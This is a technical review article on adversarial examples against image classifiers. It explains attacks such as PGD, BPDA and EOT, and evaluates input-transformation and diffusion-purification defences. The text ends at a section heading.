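# Defending models against adversarial perturbations by changing their inputs or training them to ignore alterations

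## What an adversarial perturbation is and what a defence must withstand

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Most research on these perturbations concerns images. An attacker changes the colour values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a model that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

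Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks. They searched for the smallest change that would make AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, put a picture in a class of their choosing, and got it to label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Their tests on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, indicate that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but about half of them still got the right label.

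Researchers quickly proposed defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that most papers proposing a defence turn out to be wrong soon after publication. Much of the field's effort has therefore gone into working out what makes a claim of robustness believable.

### The attacker's problem

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A loss, L(f(x), y), measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. A probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 yields a loss of 4.6.

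The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that the loss depends on, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that number rises. Training uses the slopes for the model's internal weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the slopes for the input instead, and moves the input so that the loss rises. In symbols, the attacker wants to

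maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is allowed. The altered image must also remain a valid image, with no value below black or above full brightness. This version of the problem is untargeted, since any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

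A limit on the largest entry of δ is a limit in the l-infinity norm. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. The main alternative is the l2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two limits allow different attacks. On an image with 3,072 colour values, an l2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move every value by about 2.3 steps, or use the whole budget to move one value by 127. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by 8 steps at once, which gives an l2 length of about 1.74, but no single value can move further than that.

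The figure of 3,072 comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size in 100 classes. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple account of how such small changes can have such a large effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. For example, a linear classifier might multiply each input by a weight, add up the results and answer "cat" if the total is positive. It might have 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and give a picture a score of +0.50.

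The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by the full budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The score drops from +0.50 to −0.46, so the model no longer classifies the image as a cat, although no colour value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. If the attacker had picked the signs at random, the shifts would mostly have cancelled, and the score would typically have changed by about 0.017.

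In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Adding inputs increases the change in score proportionally without changing the l-infinity size of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits.

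Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around any given image for the same trick to work. They proposed the fast gradient sign method, which changes every input value by ε in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack works, but the explanation for it is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption of near-linearity. The arithmetic above shows that tiny changes can accumulate in high dimensions, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

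### How attacks search

One big step is a crude way to climb a curved surface. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small ones, and it became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to train models and to test them. For an l-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
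2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid colour range, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient at xₜ and Π pulls the result back as in step 4. Under an l2 budget, the attack uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its sign, and shrinks the perturbation whenever its length exceeds the budget.

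A model's accuracy under attack depends on how many steps the attack takes. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist perturbations of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

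That conjecture holds only if PGD is set up well for the model in question. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes of failure. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing the model's answers. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the model looks robust. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction an attack should follow without removing the weakness.

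AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. One of these increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other increases a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the scores and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks matters because one can fail where another succeeds. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the other version of PGD reduced it to zero.

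Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

An attacker can also do without the target model's gradients by using transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made against one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this from the start. On MNIST, perturbations built against a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors in a network with two layers of 100 units, while larger random noise caused none. Transfer is usually weaker than a direct attack. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 model using 7-step PGD, its accuracy was 64.2% against perturbations made on a separately trained copy and 50.0%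 against those made on the model itself. Still, an attacker who cannot see inside a system may be able to train a similar model and sometimes fool the system with perturbations made on it.

### What the attacker knows

A claim of robustness always assumes a particular threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, budget and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the defence and the model, including its weights. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence. A black-box attacker can only query the system or attack a substitute model.

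Nearly every defence looks good when tested against a grey-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues, who call this attacker "zero-knowledge", see no justification for studying it and treat success against it as the bare minimum. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that one should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A defender may keep a secret, as cryptographers keep keys, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet that standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

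The proper test of a security claim is therefore an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs to find only one that does. The failure of an off-the-shelf attack is poor evidence that a new defence is sound, because the attack's designers tuned it on earlier models and defences. The new defence may just have broken an assumption that the attack relied on.

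An adaptive test reported in a paper is also weak evidence that the defence is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, almost all of which their inventors had already tested adaptively, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using only known techniques. The inventors had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without reworking it for their own.

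Software can partly automate the work of adapting an attack to a defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence out of reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack did, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks therefore looks slightly too strong. It is hard to say how much a determined person could find that the software misses, and a good AutoAttack score should be read with that uncertainty in mind.

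### What the accuracy figures mean

Studies of defences report two main numbers: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the defended model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under a stated attack. Neither is much use alone. A model that answers "cat" to every input is immune to perturbation, but on CIFAR-10 it would score only 10% on both.

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, which depends on the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. Nobody can check every perturbation, because 8 steps either way on 3,072 values gives a number of candidates about 3,780 digits long, so only a mathematical proof can supply a lower bound. Better attacks can only lower the estimate, since a successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable but a failed one doesn't prove that it is safe. For example, the robust accuracy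 measured for the model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 56.1% to 45.8% under better attacks, without any change to the model.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about current benchmarks, that a high score may reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. It also objects to reliance on a single budget. The customary l-infinity budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the l2 equivalents are 0.5 and 3.0. Varying the l2 budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

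Some simple checks reveal when an attack is weak. Athalye and colleagues note that an attack with no limit on its budget should reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero, since the attacker can replace the whole image, and that a larger budget should never help the defender. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) shows the value of these checks. It tested PGD on two vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, as they answered questions about pictures. At a budget of 8/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama 3.2 Vision's from 42.8% to 33.0%.

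At a budget of 255/255, which places no limit on the perturbation, LLaVA still answered 51.4% of questions correctly. A model can guess some answers without looking at the picture, so expecting zero accuracy may be too strict, but an attacker who can choose any picture ought to push accuracy below 51.4%. Llama's accuracy rose to 37.4% at 128/255, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Sampling error on 500 questions might explain part of the rise. Fox and colleagues took Llama's smaller losses at large budgets as a sign of robustness, but a weak attack seems at least as likely an explanation.

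### Where defences act

The proposed defences differ mainly in where they intervene. Some change the input before it reaches the model, by compressing it, coarsening its colours, or adding noise and rebuilding it with a generative model. Others change the representation, for example by giving the model the same image at several resolutions at once. Adversarial training changes the model itself by adding perturbed images, with their correct labels, to the training examples. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, which allows a proof of robustness. A separate detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to recognise altered inputs so that the system can refuse them.

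## The case for simple changes to the input: compression, coarser values and randomness

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation hardly affects a model. Supporters of input transformations take this as a sign that perturbations are fragile, and that anything which disrupts their pattern should make them ineffective. The content of a photograph is much more robust. People can still recognise a dog after the image has been JPEG-compressed, reduced to eight shades per colour or cropped at the edges, and a model can learn to do the same. Supporters therefore propose making a change of this kind to every image before the model processes it, in the hope of removing the perturbation while keeping the content recognisable.

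Most of these transformations take little computation and work in front of any classifier. They also don't require the defender to guess which attack is coming, which Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, saw as an advantage over training a model on perturbed images. More recently, *MAPE* (2026) describes input transformations as the main defence against black-box attackers.

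### How the transformations work

JPEG compression cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from very smooth to very fine. Quantization then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number, usually larger for finer patterns, and rounds the result. If the divisor is 40, a pattern of strength 15 becomes 0.375, which rounds to zero, so the pattern disappears. Perturbations contain a lot of weak, fine detail, so rounding removes much of them. Stronger patterns survive, which fits the statement in *MAPE* that JPEG stops only perturbations with a low budget.

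Reducing the number of colour levels is simpler. Guo and colleagues kept 3 bits per colour value, which leaves 8 levels instead of the usual 256. Rounding to so few levels often removes small changes.

Total-variation smoothing discards a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. It looks for an image z that minimises

mismatch with the kept pixels + λ × TV(z),

where TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how strongly the method prefers smooth images. A perturbation makes neighbouring pixels differ slightly, which raises the total variation without making the picture fit any better, so the rebuilt image tends to lose it. Some real texture goes too.

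Image quilting replaces the whole picture with pieces of other images. Guo and colleagues cut a million patches of 5 by 5 pixels from clean training images, then rebuilt each input from the patches that most resembled it, joining them along the least visible seams. In some experiments, they chose at random among the ten closest patches. Every pixel in the result comes from a clean image, but the attacker can still influence which patches the method picks.

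Random cropping and rescaling move the perturbation relative to the model's input grid. Guo and colleagues took 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each 224-by-224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the model's predictions.

Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of on-off switches, with more of them on for brighter values. With ten switches, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. A small change in brightness usually flips no switch, so it can't add to the combined effect of many small changes.

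### What Guo and colleagues found

Guo and colleagues tested all of these except thermometer encoding on ImageNet. Their main model was ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network that gets about 76% of unaltered test images right. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, a repeated version of that method, and DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both search for perturbations with a small l2 norm. Without a defence, almost all the attacks succeeded.

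With the network unchanged, averaging over random crops gave the right answer on 40–60% of perturbed images, and smoothing and quilting did so on 30–40%. Retraining the network on transformed images improved the results greatly, and quilting then withstood 80–90% of perturbations made against the original network. The best combination applied cropping, smoothing and quilting to images before passing them to a different network. Its accuracy was 75.1% on unaltered images and between 70.4% and 71.5% under the four attacks.

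Guo and colleagues also gave the attacker the retrained network's weights but still hid the transformation. Colour reduction and JPEG now did badly. Depending on the attack, accuracy was 41–50% with cropping, 31–48% with smoothing and 31–40% with quilting. For comparison, they tested a network that other researchers had trained on perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. It scored 69.2% against that attack but only 1.8% against DeepFool. This was probably their best evidence that transformations generalise to new attacks better than training does.

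However, the attacker in these experiments never knows about the transformation. Guo and colleagues argued that smoothing and quilting would also withstand an attacker who did, because both are random and include steps that are hard to differentiate, which would make it hard to compute a gradient through them. But they left attacks designed to defeat these transformations to future work, and perturbations that are hard to find could still exist.

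### What rounding does to the arithmetic

Colour reduction removes a small change to a pixel value unless the change crosses a rounding threshold. With 3 bits, the eight levels lie about 36 steps apart on the 0–255 scale, with a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring levels. A value of 50 rounds down to 36, but if the attacker raises it by 8, it crosses the threshold at about 55 and rounds up to 73. A value of 40 also rounds to 36, and still does after the attacker raises it to 48.

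If colour values are evenly spread and the levels are 36 apart, an attacker with a budget of 8 can push about 8/36, or 22%, of the values over a threshold in a chosen direction. The other 78% don't change, but each value that crosses jumps by a full level, about four and a half times as far as the attacker moved it. These two effects cancel on average, so the mean change is still 8.

In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs and weights of ±0.01, about 675 inputs would cross a rounding threshold. Each would shift the score by 0.01 × 1/7, or about 0.0014, for a total of 0.96. This is the same shift as without rounding, and it again takes the score from +0.50 to −0.46. The attacker chooses which values to push and in which direction, so every jump lowers the score. Random noise doesn't have this effect because about as many values jump up as down.

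Rounding can make the attack easier when the perturbation's l2 norm is limited. If a value is one step below a threshold, the attacker only has to raise it by one step for the rounded value to change by 36. The attacker can therefore concentrate the whole perturbation on values that are already close to a threshold.

Real networks aren't linear and real colour values aren't evenly spread, so rounding will spoil some perturbations made without allowing for it. But there is little reason to expect it to remove the weakness. Rounding affects the attacker's gradient more dramatically. It turns a smooth slope into a staircase, which is flat except at the jumps, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value is zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose a perturbation.

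### Getting around a masked gradient

This is gradient masking, which Athalye and colleagues call "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes it inevitable. Rounding and other steps without a usable slope produce missing or wrong gradients. Random transformations change the gradient each time the attacker computes it. Very long chains of computation, as in defences that repeatedly rebuild the image with a generative model, can make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow extremely large.

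For steps with no usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues developed Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the input through the system to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works out the slopes from the output back to the input. BPDA keeps the real transformation in the forward pass and substitutes something smooth for it in the backward pass. Many transformations return an image close to the original, so the simplest substitute is to pretend that the transformation did nothing. If g is the transformation and f is the model, the attacker uses

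gradient of f(g(x)) with respect to x ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x).

To attack colour reduction, the attacker rounds the image, finds which changes to the rounded image would raise the loss, and makes those changes to the unrounded one. After enough small steps, some pixel values cross rounding thresholds. The gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but the errors tend to average out. When Athalye and colleagues replaced the real transformation with the smooth substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

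For random steps, the standard answer is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. The attacker can't predict which crop or which noise the defender will draw, but knows how the defender draws them. So the attacker looks for one perturbation that works on average:

maximise the average of L(f(t(x + δ)), y) over random transformations t.

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker can draw, say, ten random transformations, compute a gradient through each, and move along the mean. Averaging tends to cancel effects specific to one draw and keep those the draws share. If a defence is both random and impossible to differentiate, an attacker can use EOT and BPDA together.

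### The 2018 audit

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from papers accepted by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2018. All nine were claimed to be robust against white-box attackers, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks completely defeated six of those and partly defeated the seventh. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, were as robust as claimed.

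The defences that transformed the input in a simple way did very badly:

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the inventors' strongest attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

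The result for Guo and colleagues' defences used the smallest budget in their paper, and the attacker could also force any wrong answer they chose. The other results used a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues allow that quilting might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works. The defence would then depend on secrecy, although a defender could perhaps treat the patch database like a key.

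Random resizing and padding shows why a large number of possibilities offers less protection than it seems to. The defence enlarged a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives more than 12,000 combinations. Its inventors called an attack over a larger range of combinations "computationally impossible". The EOT attack worked by sampling combinations instead of covering them all. It reduced accuracy to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

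The original tests of thermometer encoding already contained evidence against it. With adversarial training, the encoded model scored 80% against a white-box attack but only 67% against perturbations made for another model. An attacker with full knowledge can also use those perturbations, so the white-box attack should have been at least as effective. BPDA later cut the encoded model's accuracy to 30%, while a model trained adversarially without the encoding still classified just under half of the images correctly. The encoding had made the model less robust, apparently because it weakened the attack used in training.

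### Many random transformations at once

In 2019 Edward Raff and colleagues responded with a more random defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). It picks a random set of transformations for each image, applies them in a random order and draws their settings at random. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists the transformations, which include JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, noise, colour changes and conversion to grey. Choosing five out of 26 transformations in order already gives about 7.9 million sequences. Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against BPDA and EOT together and reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences on ImageNet.

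That test was much more demanding than the ones Guo and colleagues had run. An attacker can sample some of the sequences instead of trying them all. The number of samples needed depends on how much the gradients vary, and how well the attack works depends on how accurate each gradient is.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the gradients Raff and colleagues used were inaccurate. For the backward pass, Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation. Each of that network's output pixels could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so it couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels across a 224-pixel image. Many of BaRT's transformations have usable gradients of their own, so Raff and colleagues didn't need to imitate them.

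Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT because the original code wasn't public, then attacked it on ten ImageNet classes with a budget of 16/255. BPDA with imitation networks left accuracy at 52.3%. A simpler version of BPDA, which treated every transformation as if it did nothing, was more effective and lowered accuracy to 36.5%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered it to 25.2%.

They then tried to build the best defence of this kind they could. They left out every transformation without a gradient and used an automated search to tune the others for robustness. The defence kept 70.8% accuracy against standard EOT, which would have looked like a major success, but their own attack reduced this to 6.3%. Accuracy was 85.5% against AutoAttack with EOT added, so a researcher who relied on this usual benchmark would have missed the weakness almost entirely.

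Their attack made the gradient estimates less noisy. Standard EOT computes a loss for each random draw and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the model's raw scores first, then used the gap between the top-scoring wrong class and the correct class as the loss. They also changed how gradients flow back through the network and carried part of each step into the next so that information built up. Accuracy levelled off only after more than a thousand steps, while many evaluations stop at 20 or 40.

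*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still calls BaRT one of the few defences to keep some robustness under tailored attacks, and cites a figure of 29% on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues got a similar 29.9% for their own tuned random defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so the robustness may well be real. In the same comparison, a model with adversarial training alone scored 45.3%. Adding adversarial training to the random defence raised its score to 41.3%, still below adversarial training alone. Randomness of this kind seems to offer some protection on small images, but less than adversarial training, which it was meant to improve on.

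### Making the gradients disagree

If EOT works because gradients from different random draws agree, a defender could train the defence so that they disagree. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) does this by putting four small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier and picking one at random for each image. Each filter adds a slight correction to the image. Training penalises the squared cosine between the gradients that pass through different filters. The cosine measures how closely two directions agree, and it is 0 when they are at right angles. Other parts of the training keep clean accuracy high and train the filters to resist perturbations made against the bare classifier.

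On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-v2 classifier, they report 84.7% clean accuracy and 60.2% robust accuracy under PGD with BPDA and EOT. Under the same kind of attack, accuracy with JPEG fell to zero on all four classifiers they tried, and accuracy with BaRT was between 0% and 11%. JPEG often did badly even against attackers who didn't know it was there. With one classifier, at a JPEG quality of 75 out of 100, a PGD attack computed against the classifier without JPEG left accuracy at 2.7%. That classifier hadn't been trained on compressed images, which may be why JPEG did worse than it did with Guo and colleagues' retrained networks.

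Training against agreement clearly helps against EOT. ResNet-v2 scored 3.7% under that attack without the penalties and 53.8% with them. The headline figure of 60% is higher because it comes from an attack that added BPDA to EOT. BPDA replaces the exact gradients of DRIFT's filters with an approximation, which made the attack weaker, so the 60% figure overstates DRIFT's robustness.

The more serious issue is how many draws the attacker averages. Guesmi and Shafique used five per step for their BPDA and EOT results. On another classifier, at 4/255, their robust accuracy under EOT fell from 57.6% with 5 draws to 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. At 8/255 it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. There are only four filters, but five random draws will miss at least one of them about 77% of the time. An attacker could instead compute one gradient for each filter and average the four, which would give the exact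 average with less computation than five draws.

Perfect disagreement between four filters wouldn't stop such an attack either. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to one another. Their average then has a cosine of 1/2 with each of them (1/√n for n filters), so a small move along it raises the loss through every filter at half the maximum rate. To a first approximation, DRIFT would halve the attacker's effective budget, which is useful but far from enough to make the perturbation fail. Guesmi and Shafique's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns perturbations made against one filter and then tried on the others.

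Two proposals from 2026 use noise to create many more than four possibilities. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. They argue that noise defeats perturbations that work only if every value is just right, while smoothing defeats those that take the image far from anything natural.

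Stalder and colleagues combined this preprocessing with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their largest model scored 74.3% under AutoAttack and 73.0% with EOT added, compared with a published 71.4% for a network of the same size without the preprocessing. For a much smaller network, the preprocessing raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%, but adding EOT lowered it to 62.4%, removing more than half of the apparent gain. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that gradient masking may explain part of the improvement at larger budgets. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, reproduced the defence on a network of that smaller size and measured 59.4%, hardly better than the 58.3% without it. Differences in training and testing could explain some of the gap between the two papers' results.

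Ye and colleagues make a much bolder claim for their own defence. They freeze an adversarially trained network and insert small adjustable functions, which they train to cope with noisy images under attack. In use, the system adds noise and then applies 50 rounds of bilateral filtering. They report that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rises from 47.0% to 76.1% under AutoAttack with EOT, while clean accuracy stays at about 82%. This would put a small network ahead of Stalder and colleagues' largest one.

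There are reasons to be wary of that result. Without the filter, accuracy falls from 74.9% with 5 draws to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, with no clear sign of levelling off. With the filter, it only falls from 80.5% to 79.7% between 5 and 30 draws. The filter may add real robustness, or it may make good gradients even harder to find. The whole gain in the unfiltered version depends on the randomness, since accuracy under attack was 37.4%, almost ten points below the original network, when Ye and colleagues switched off the noise.

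Their measurements also suggest that 30 draws are too few. Without the filter, gradients from different noise draws have an average cosine of about 0.001. If the gradients are of similar length, the part they share accounts for only about a thousandth of a typical gradient's squared length. After averaging 20 draws, the squared length of the random part is still about 50 times that of the shared part. Taking many steps also averages out some of this noise, so the attack may still work, but its gradient estimates are very poor.

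The tiny cosine could still be good news for the defender if it means that the shared gradient is small, so that no single perturbation does much harm across the noise draws. But training might instead have made the individual gradients large and erratic, with an ordinary, exploitable gradient underneath. A cosine ignores length, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Ye and colleagues also found 75.7% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but random answers hamper that attack too. A run with a thousand or more draws per step, using the less noisy loss of Sitawarin and colleagues, would be far more informative.

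As of December 2026, no outside group appears to have published an attack designed against DRIFT, DIGN or the noise-and-filter defence, so their reported robust accuracies come mainly from tests by their inventors.

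## The case for rebuilding the input with a diffusion model

Compression and smoothing filters treat every image in much the same way, regardless of content. A generative model might do better because it learns what natural images look like. If an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that it differs slightly from anything a camera would produce, the model could replace it with a similar natural picture, which should still show a dog but no longer contain the perturbation. Researchers call this adversarial purification.

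Purification has the same practical advantages as simpler transformations. It works in front of an existing classifier, and it isn't tied to any particular attack because the purifier learns only from ordinary images. Early purifiers used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images by being trained against a second network, or autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which instead uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators.

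### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model uses a neural network trained to estimate the random noise added to clean images. To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. DiffPure runs only the last part of this process, starting from the suspicious image with some noise added.

The noising formula is

x(t) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where x is the input, including any perturbation, and the noise is a fresh random draw for each colour value. As t runs from 0 to 1, α falls from 1 to nearly 0, so the image fades and the noise takes over. Nie and colleagues mostly used t = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.15 on ImageNet.

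With a common noise schedule, t = 0.1 makes α about 0.90. The image keeps 95% of its contrast, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually put colour values on a scale from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation equals about 41 steps on the 0–255 scale. The same scaling that reduces the image's contrast shrinks a perturbation of 8 steps to 7.6.

The purifier then works back towards t = 0. At each step the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the purifier computes

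next x = (x − β/√(1 − α) · estimated noise) / √(1 − β) + a little fresh noise,

where β is a small number that sets how much noise the step removes. After about 100 steps, the classifier labels the result.

The value of t must be large enough for the noise to remove the perturbation but small enough to preserve the image's content. With too much noise, the purifier may turn a dog into a cat. When Nie and colleagues raised t, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best value was 0.075 for l-infinity perturbations and 0.15 for an attack that slightly bends the image instead of changing its colours.

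Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, tried to reduce this trade-off with GDMP, a method that pulls the image back towards the input at each denoising step. Even a perturbed input is close to the clean original, so the pull helps preserve the content and allows more noise. If the pull is too strong, it also brings back the perturbation. They reported 90.1% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10.

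The theory behind DiffPure gives it only limited support. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of perturbed images closer to that of clean ones, but not that the two are close at t = 0.1. They also proved a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean original, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that this limit is never smaller than the perturbation itself.

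The noise is about five times as large as the perturbation on each colour value, but the perturbation forms one pattern across all 3,072 values. Its total length is 7.6 × √3,072, or about 421 steps, while the part of the noise that lies along the same direction is typically about 41 steps. The perturbation is therefore still about ten times as large as the noise in the direction the attacker chose. The noise hides the pattern without erasing it, so the result depends on how the denoising network handles the pattern.

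### The original results

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy. They tested 512 images using AutoAttack with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, without extra data, reached 65.24% robust accuracy.

DiffPure's lead was larger against kinds of perturbation that a network had not been trained on. A network trained on l-infinity perturbations scored 49.0% against those, while DiffPure scored 70.0%. Against l2 perturbations with a budget of 1, the network scored 19.2% and DiffPure 70.9%. Against the bending attack, the network scored 4.8% and DiffPure 55.0%. DiffPure also did better than older purifiers on photographs of faces. The attack there had a budget of 16/255 and combined EOT with BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation. DiffPure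 kept 90.6% accuracy, the best GAN kept 75.0% and an autoencoder kept none.

Nie and colleagues acknowledged that running the network so many times makes DiffPure too slow for real-time use. It also can't repair changes to an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

### Getting the attacker's gradient right

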